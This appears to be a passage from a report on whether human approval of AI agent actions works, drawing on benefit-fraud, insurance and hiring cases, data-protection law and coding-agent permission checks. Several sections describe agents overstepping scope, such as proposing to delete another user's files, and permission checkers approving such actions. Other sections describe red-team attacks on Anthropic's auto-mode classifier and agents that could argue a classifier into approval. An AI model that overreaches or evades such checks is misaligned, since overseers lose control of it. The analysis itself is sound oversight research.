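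One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a plan of many steps as the agent carries it out. This reply is less persuasive for Ana's gate, because a request to move one meeting is closer to a single search result. The loss of knowledge is the more serious worry there. Mitchell and colleagues argue from research in related settings, though, and don't measure the same approvers before and after a long period of overseeing an agent.

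### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

A low catch rate can mean that reviewers can't tell bad requests from good ones, or that they can but rarely say no. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors and unfairness in an AI system's output. In the paper, sensitivity is the ability to detect errors, and response bias is the tendency to report an error on given evidence. For an approver, response bias is the readiness to reject a request.

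In the simplest version of the theory, every request gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Bad requests look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything above a personal cut-off. Let *H* be the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects and *F* the share of good ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, sensitivity is

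*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A reviewer who rejects good and bad requests equally often has a sensitivity of zero, however strict they are.

Measuring how well reviewers distinguish unsafe requests from good ones requires the approval rate for each. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For instance, the agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file after filling it, several steps earlier, with data the user wanted to keep private. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the good ones.

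These reviewers have *H* = 45% and *F* = 8.3%, so *d*′ = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26, which means they could tell unsafe requests from good ones to some extent. If they had been urged to be stricter until they caught 80% of the unsafe requests, then at the same sensitivity they would also have rejected about 34% of the good ones. To catch more without rejecting more good requests, they would have needed higher sensitivity, which depends partly on what the prompt shows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation and training among the things that stop people from noticing the relevant cues.

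Reviewers also have a good reason to become less strict when bad requests are rare. Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should reject a request only if the evidence is more typical of a bad request than of a good one by a factor of at least

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a wrong rejection/cost of a wrong approval).

If half the requests are bad and both mistakes are equally harmful, this factor is 1. If only 3% are bad, it rises to about 32, so the reviewer should approve even quite suspicious requests. If a wrong approval is also 50 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the factor falls to about 0.65. A lead who almost never sees a bad override is therefore right to relax about trivial losses, but not about the school run. But the lead may apply the same relaxed standard to both.

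### A thousand requests

If 30 of an agent's 1,000 approval requests are harmful, people would stop about 4 of them at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, while the automated check would stop about 27 at its rate of 89%.

The table includes wrong rejections to show how often a rejection is right. The testers' row is based on the assumption that they approve 97% of all requests, as Claude Code's users do. The automated check's row uses a wrong-rejection rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic measured for an earlier version of the check on its employees' commands. The rows therefore combine figures from different tests and are only illustrative.

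| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped, of 30 | Good requests rejected, of 970 | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Testers' catch rate, 97% of requests approved | 4 | 26 | 14% |
| Conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues | 14 | 81 | 14% |
| Automated check | 27 | 4 | 87% |

The first two reviewers each reject 30 requests and approve 970. An operator who knows only that the approval rate is 97% can't tell perfect review from review that misses 26 of the 30 harmful requests, and so may be relying on a safeguard that catches only 4 of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are only a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy specifies.

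The rejections made by the volunteers in the third row are correct less often here than in their own study because harmful requests are now rare. When half of 1,000 requests are harmful, the same two rates give 225 correct rejections and 42 mistaken ones, so 84% are correct. If only 30 of the 1,000 are harmful, six out of seven rejections are mistakes. Approvers who repeatedly learn that they have delayed a colleague without good reason will probably become slower to reject.

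The share of harmful requests may also help explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap it explains.

### Decisions about somebody else

In a few experiments, the reviewer's decision affects a third person, as the team lead's decision affects Ana. For *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), Zhang, Guo and Li asked 300 people to write a message and then compare it with an agent's version, which revealed sensitive information. In one scenario, the message told a friend about another job candidate's traumatic experience. In another, a therapist's Facebook post described a patient's recovery. The other four scenarios involved the participant's own secrets or confidential information from work.

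Participants chose between their own draft and the agent's message before seeing any mention of privacy, and 48% preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. They then rated how harmful the disclosures were. By these ratings, harmful disclosure would rise from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's message accepted it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both accepted it too.

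So participants accepted disclosures that they considered harmful once someone pointed them out. Only 28.3% both chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. The others mostly gave reasons such as tone or wording. A lead could likewise approve Ben's request because the assistant explained it well. However, the totals combine all six scenarios, and the messages came from models that are now several generations old. The participants also rated the harm on behalf of the candidate and the patient, who might have rated it differently.

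Hiring experiments come closer to a trade-off between people, because choosing one applicant means turning down another. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and the applicants were real people who could earn a few euros from the decision. Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which system they had, and that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

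Participants followed the two systems equally often. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but those with the generic system discriminated against women. A warning that the advice may be unfair therefore wasn't enough to neutralise its effect. That effect was modest, though. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

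A University of Washington experiment found far more deference. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally well qualified, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people picked candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but selected those favoured by a biased system up to 90% of the time. The equal qualifications may explain the difference from Gaudeul and colleagues' results. A recommendation can decide the choice when nothing else separates the candidates, whereas the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study could see differences in education, income and interview scores. An approver who can't compare Ana's loss with Ben's gain may be in a position closer to that of the Washington participants, and so be easy to sway.

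Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer, put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted better guidance on when to override the AI system. This may be the most useful warning for Ana. A lead who is alert, understands the request and distrusts the assistant may still approve the move, because the job includes meeting the deadline but not protecting the school run.

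### What counts as a catch

Anthropic could count catches because its researchers had deliberately made the swapped command dangerous, so approving it was always a mistake. But overriding a user's interests can be right, and a lead who approves moving the meeting in the week of a deadline may have decided well.

Even in Yan's study, the standard for overreach was open to dispute. The study counted calling the airport as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 88% of the people who judged every action approved the call, presumably because they found it helpful. Excluding the call, they blocked 68% of the overreach instead of 60%.

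Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of unfairness. For overrides, the operator could use a written rule, a panel of informed colleagues, or the affected user's own judgement after the event. Each could give a different catch rate for the same approver, because Ana might call a decision wrong that a panel thinks reasonable.

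Reviewers may disagree even about commands. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because these reviewers were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how often people would disagree. But they disagreed mainly about how much risk to accept, and people judging overrides are likely to disagree in the same way about how much one person may lose for the benefit of others.

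Small errors in the standard matter a lot when bad overrides are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 overrides are wrong, an approver rejects exactly those 30, and a panel later misjudges 5% of the bad overrides and 5% of the good ones. On average, the panel will call 28.5 of the bad overrides wrong, but also 48.5 of the 970 good ones. The approver stopped only 28.5 of these 77 overrides, so a perfect approver appears to have a catch rate of 37%.

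The testers' 13.6% therefore can't serve as an estimate for the team lead. The ways review fails are more likely to be the same for both, because tiredness, missing information and the rarity of bad requests don't depend on what the request is about. An operator can measure these failures most clearly by testing the lead with overrides that nobody would defend, such as moving a meeting into someone's hour of urgent medical treatment to allow a longer lunch. A lead who rejects these may still approve closer cases too readily.

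## Human sign-off in decisions against individuals

Long before people shared AI agents, public agencies and insurers had staff approve automated decisions that cost one person money and saved it for a common fund. A benefits agency that stops a payment protects the people who finance the benefits, and an insurer that refuses a claim holds down costs for everyone else on the plan. These approvals resemble Ana's case more than approvals of shell commands do, because the approver isn't the person who loses. The losses were also real. But there is usually a right answer about whether a claimant committed fraud, while people can reasonably disagree about whether Ana should give up her hour.

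### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. According to Government Technology, the system operated without human backup and decided cases dating back to 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that it flagged 53,633 cases. The state then reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

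That first review covered cases the computer had decided alone. The final one also covered cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, so it allows a comparison. The figures come from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
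|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the state reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70%, and planned to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as those that didn't. The investigators may account for some of the difference, but the cases that reached them may also have been stronger from the start. Even with an investigator involved, more than four in ten findings were reversed.

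An interim review explains why human involvement didn't help more. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a cook earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the cook wrongly appears to have worked while claiming, whether a computer or an investigator does the calculation.

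Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the agency already had new information that had arrived after the original decision. A phone call or a short wait might have prevented more than a fifth of the reversed findings. The equivalent for Ana's team is to ask her about the school run before anyone decides.

The agency replied that most people whose cases it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. A reversal therefore doesn't always mean that the person was owed the money. The agency also reversed any wage-averaging case in which the employer didn't supply weekly figures, as often happened, so some of these people may have committed fraud that nobody could prove.

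The agency said that after August 2015 only trained staff made fraud findings, but John Philo of the Sugar Law Center alleged that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases" (Michigan Public, 2016). The reviews covered only earlier cases, so they don't show who was right.

### Cigna's denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the health insurer Cigna used to review bills for tests and treatments. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, called medical directors, to sign the denial.

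Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director had denied 121,000 claims in two months. The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that fifty took ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

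One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Patients have already had their treatment by then, and most pay nothing extra. Cigna also said the savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) added that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm.

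The 94% approval rate is compatible with mass denials. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx would have approved 4.7 million claims over the same period. Whether code-matching counts as an algorithm also matters little here, because a doctor who signs without reading adds nothing in either case.

Patients sued Cigna, and the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions. Cigna called the central claim about 1.2 seconds inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. The patients alleged "superficial rubber-stamping" and argued that California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care is necessary.

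No court has decided who is right. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits. The judge let some plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had competed unfairly. The two sides were still taking testimony in August 2026, and their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

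### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013, the tax authorities began scoring applications for risk with a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect ones. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the authorities approved low-risk applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label the parent a fraudster.

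The civil servant received no explanation of the score. A reviewer who knows only that an application is suspicious has to guess what to check, and may treat the score as evidence. The tax authorities also had a financial reason to find fraud, because they had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the new methods. They could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature.

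The tax authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family, so human review came too late to prevent the suspension. Some later steps involved no judgment. Parents labelled fraudsters who had to repay more than €3,000 were automatically recorded as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and so lost the right to repay in instalments.

By 2021, some 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Amnesty International blames the model in part, along with harsh laws, rigid interpretation and officials who ignored warnings.

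One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International concluded that using this input amounted to racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty rejected this because citizenship affected the score. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of personal data in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), inspectors should not have kept records of second nationalities or used them to decide whom to investigate. Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, told parliament that the ministry had endorsed the authority's conclusions.

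In October 2025, Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* criticised the authority for not taking firmer action against other tax algorithms, after a news site reported that more than 50 of them were illegal. The tax office called that exaggerated, because the authority had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the law.

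### Why approval failed

In all three cases, someone other than the approver bore the loss from a mistake. When a Cigna doctor wrongly signed a denial, the patient got the bill, and when a Dutch civil servant wrongly saw fraud, the recipient had to repay the benefits. An approver can still be conscientious, but that requires caring about a loss that falls on someone else.

The approvers often lacked information or time as well. The Dutch civil servants had the application but no explanation of its score. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors could have opened the file but didn't have time at the rate they worked. Faster computers or better summaries wouldn't have helped them if Cigna had then sent them more claims.

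Cigna and the Dutch tax authorities also measured the wrong things. Cigna tracked how many cases its doctors cleared, and the Dutch tax authorities had to show how much money they had recovered, but neither measure falls when a decision wrongly goes against an innocent person. The Michigan documents don't mention such pressure on investigators, and most of the reversals there came from a bad rule, so changing how approvers were paid or measured wouldn't have been enough.

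Appeals did not make up for weak approval either. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In Michigan, appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, while 62,784 had not been appealed, so only about 7% went to appeal. If Ana's operator waits for complaints, it will probably hear about few of the bad overrides.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They show that a superior who doesn't know enough to compare the options will often accept a subordinate's proposal. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps formal authority.

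In their model, the superior learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder, which is costly. If the superior is informed, the superior chooses the option worth most to him or her, which has value *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes his or her own favourite, which is worth α*B* to the superior on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before the cost of effort, the superior can therefore expect

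*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose the team lead investigates one request in twenty and the assistant always has a proposal, so *E* = 5% and *e* = 100%. The lead has formal authority over every request, but the assistant has real authority over 95% of them.

The model also explains why a sensible lead might choose not to read. Suppose *B* is 100 points and α is 0.9, because the lead and the assistant both aim for a time that suits most of the team. The assistant's proposals are worth 90 points on average if the lead reads nothing, and reading everything adds only 10 points by letting the lead make the best choices. Reading isn't worthwhile if the lead values the effort it takes at more than 10 points. Ana's loss doesn't enter the calculation unless the lead already cares about it.

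Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded. This fits the reported conditions at Cigna, although a code-matching program has no preferences to pursue. The people who wrote the list of approved diagnoses held the real authority there. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, which a presentation estimated would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The decision to add the test mattered far more than any later sign-off on a denial. For a shared assistant, someone should review the trigger and the weights at least as carefully as the individual requests.

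### Who gets the blame

A human signature also affects who is held responsible afterwards. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the human nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over what it did. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

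One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the control room had displayed misleading information about a valve. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after its speed sensors iced over, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling.

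The three benefit and insurance cases fit this account only partly. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, and reporters named the doctors with the most denials. But the patients sued the company, the Dutch regulator fined the minister, and Michigan's agency acknowledged errors in its own procedures. The nearest human seems more likely to be blamed for one conspicuous accident than for thousands of similar decisions, where the pattern suggests the organisation is at fault.

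For Ana's team, a single missed pick-up is therefore the more dangerous case for the lead. The log would record that the lead clicked "approve" at 10:42, and the operator could call it human error. Whether this is fair depends on what the lead saw, how many requests came that morning, and whether rejecting one would have caused trouble. If the operator wants the lead to answer for the decision, it has to provide enough information and time to decide, and let the lead reject requests without trouble.

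### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that a human be able to override the machine's advice, and some require the human's contribution to be "meaningful". Green makes two objections to all of them.

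Some policies require people to review the decisions of government algorithms, but people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They misjudge when an algorithm is wrong, and sometimes override it when it is right. The policies can also do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or unsuitable algorithm. If the algorithm then goes wrong, the government can blame the staff who were supposed to catch the errors.

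Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before it adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one for this kind of decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and the evidence. For Ana's team, this means the operator would have to test whether the lead stops bad overrides before relying on the lead to do so.

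One could object that imperfect review is still better than none, since Michigan's 44% is well below its 85%. Green would presumably answer that agencies have other options. An agency that had known about the 44% in advance could have given up the wage-averaging rule, or not accused people of fraud on this evidence. His argument is weaker where no such alternative exists, as when somebody has to decide between Ana and Carla whatever the quality of the review.

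### Do overseers correct discrimination or add to it?

One reason to put a human in charge is to catch an algorithm that treats some groups unfairly. In a related study, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked 554 online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Each worker read short descriptions of 25 real defendants, and some workers also saw the predictions of a statistical risk assessment.

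Workers who saw the risk assessment's prediction made more accurate estimates than those who didn't, but less accurate ones than the risk assessment alone. They were also poor at telling when the assessment or they themselves had made a mistake. Seeing the prediction raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. Green and Chen call this a disparate interaction, because the unfairness comes from how people respond to a prediction and can arise even if the prediction is fair.

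Green and Chen's workers, who added a bias of their own, weren't judges, and their answers didn't send anyone to jail. But the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring and lending experiment didn't reliably correct discrimination either. They passed on a bias from the system that advised them.

Suppose Ana's assistant proposes the same mix of good and bad overrides against everyone on the team. If the lead scrutinises requests that would harm close colleagues but approves those that would harm Ana without much scrutiny, her interests will be overridden more often than the others'. An operator can look for this by comparing how often the lead rejects overrides against each member, although a team of five may take years to produce enough cases.

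### When EU law counts a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article, mainly to clarify when organisations may use automated decisions.

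The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as "solely" automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention, so a human click alone is not enough to avoid that label. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final guidance, published that July, expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out.

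Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the authority's earlier advice to the government on tax algorithms, gives more detail. The official must be able to judge whether the system was right to select this person, which requires knowing how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The official must also act after the system selects the person but before the person feels the effects. The suspension of payments in the childcare affair would fail on timing alone. The authority's letter on risk selection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) repeats the point, listing as a condition that significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.

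The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold banks scores estimating how likely people were to repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

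By the same reasoning, an assistant's proposal could count as the decision if the lead almost always follows it. The court set no percentage. A high approval rate could result from either deference or careful review, so the operator would need other evidence to tell which.

### Small losses and the legal threshold

Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and moving one meeting probably isn't among them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that ordinary checks that take a person some time or effort normally fall below the threshold, but lasting or repeated effects may exceed it. It cites 2023 rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court on Uber and Ola drivers. Automated decisions affected how much work the drivers got, and it mattered that the decisions came one after another, each with a financial effect.

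The courier whom a delivery platform keeps rerouting for other customers' benefit therefore has a stronger case than Ana if the detours reduce the courier's pay. The rulings also support tracking each user's cumulative loss, because a regulator may consider a series of actions together even when the agent treats each one separately. The rule depends on whether this type of decision can harm people, so an operator can't avoid it by showing that a particular courier benefited overall.

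### The newer rules

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

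The Act made the test more explicit but reduced the consequences of failing it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people, let them comment, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Those limits would apply if an agent refused Carla a shift because of her treatment, but might not if it refused Ben one because of his sales figures.

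California's rules give the most concrete definition. The state's privacy agency finalised them in September 2025, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The decisions covered include those about jobs, pay, housing, loans, education and health care. A business escapes these duties only if a human is really involved, which means that the human must:

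1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
2. review and analyse that output, together with any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A doctor who signed fifty denials in ten seconds would not meet the second requirement, however qualified. Ben would satisfy the definition if he read everything and had permission to move the meeting. The definition does not exclude approvers who benefit, so it would not by itself ensure Ana a fair decision.

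Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates how companies design high-risk systems, including those for hiring, for assessing credit, and for allocating work based on people's behaviour or traits. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override them. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU originally set August 2026 as the date the rules would start to apply to these uses, then moved to postpone it to December 2027.

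Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it over many decisions. A tired overseer might never press even an excellent override button.

### Would one click pass?

These rules all allow approval by a single click. A lead who spends three minutes on the request, sees the school run and Ana's cumulative loss, and is free to refuse has made a human decision, whereas clicking within a second of seeing "Move weekly meeting to 15:00?" is not one.

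| Rule | What the human has to do | What follows if the click was empty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Assess the case before it takes effect, with the power to change the result | The decision is unlawful unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it |
| UK, 2025 Act | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | The organisation owes the person notice, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest it, and needs a further legal ground if it used sensitive data |
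| California | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The business must give notice and access, and usually a way to opt out |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, disregard, override and stop the system | The provider is at fault if the design prevents real oversight, and the user organisation if it chose an unsuitable overseer |

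The operator would also have to prove that the review took place. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects an organisation to be able to account for the human's role, so that the person affected can challenge the decision in court. A log entry with a name and a time won't show that the lead reviewed the request. It would help to record what the lead saw, how long the request was open and why the lead approved it, though a lead in a hurry can leave a request open without reading it and enter "business need" as the reason every time.

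## Changes that make approval more reliable

A lead who gives "business need" as the reason every time may be getting more requests than they can read, or requests that don't show who would lose out. The operator can address both problems and then test whether the lead's decisions improve.

### Approving a plan or a rule

Claude Code already lets people approve a whole plan. In its plan mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent explores the files and writes a proposal but normally can't edit anything until the user approves. The user can let the agent carry out the plan under automated checks, approve it but review each edit, or send it back. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than single prompts, but it doesn't show that they notice more harm to others.

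For Ana's team, the equivalent would be a plan for the quarter. Suppose the assistant wants to move nine weekly meetings, and eight of the moves are bad for Ana. Nine separate requests would show the lead one small loss at a time, while a plan could show each person's total and make it obvious that Ana nearly always loses out. But a lead who skims the plan approves all nine moves with one click. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers also tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says. The gate should therefore release only the changes listed in the plan and hold any others.

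A standing rule can remove even more requests. The team might agree that the awkward slot rotates, that nobody takes it twice in a row, and that school runs are off limits. Moves that follow the rule then need no approval. Ana can object while the team is writing the rule, before anyone knows who will want which slot. The rotation also spreads the losses, so everyone can come out ahead over a year.

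The best evidence for stating rules in advance comes from coding agents. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files as well, and the checker approved. Across the tasks, the three checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the intended scope.

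In 132 of the 143 such actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. The researchers then added a short statement of which files, jobs or services the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions. The checkers wrongly approved 8–26% of them, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stronger checker models didn't reliably help. When the agents redid 128 tasks with the statements included, none proposed an action outside the stated scope.

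The researchers took these statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Ana's team will write an imperfect rule, and nobody tested how well partial rules work. The team should also store its rule in the software. Claude Code follows a limit that a user states in conversation, but can lose it when it shortens a long conversation to save space. If Ana told the assistant in March to leave three o'clock alone, that instruction might be gone by June.

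### Automated review first

Software can also review the routine actions, so that people see only the rest. In Anthropic's auto mode, a proposed action goes through up to four steps:

1. Deny, ask and allow rules apply first, but the software suspends allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost anything.
2. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project go ahead without further review.
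3. A second model, called the classifier, checks most of the others. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, and reasons at more length only about the actions it has flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the longer second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

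The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A shared assistant needs the same protection, because a fluent argument for the three o'clock slot shouldn't count as evidence that Ana can spare the hour. The classifier also has "hard denies", which are actions it should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the company. Organisations can add their own.

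In production in May and June 2026, 6.3% of flagged manual sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model rated each flagged session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm rated 7 or higher as serious, such as deleting rows from a live database, and found a similar gap at every other severity level it tested.

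These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the comparison. The announcement doesn't give the flagging rates, so the figures support auto mode but don't show how much harm it prevents.

One advantage of an automated check is that its developer can repeatedly attack and repair it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier and told Anthropic about some of those that worked. After the repairs, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier caught about half of the previously successful attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

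### A classifier can't consent for Ana

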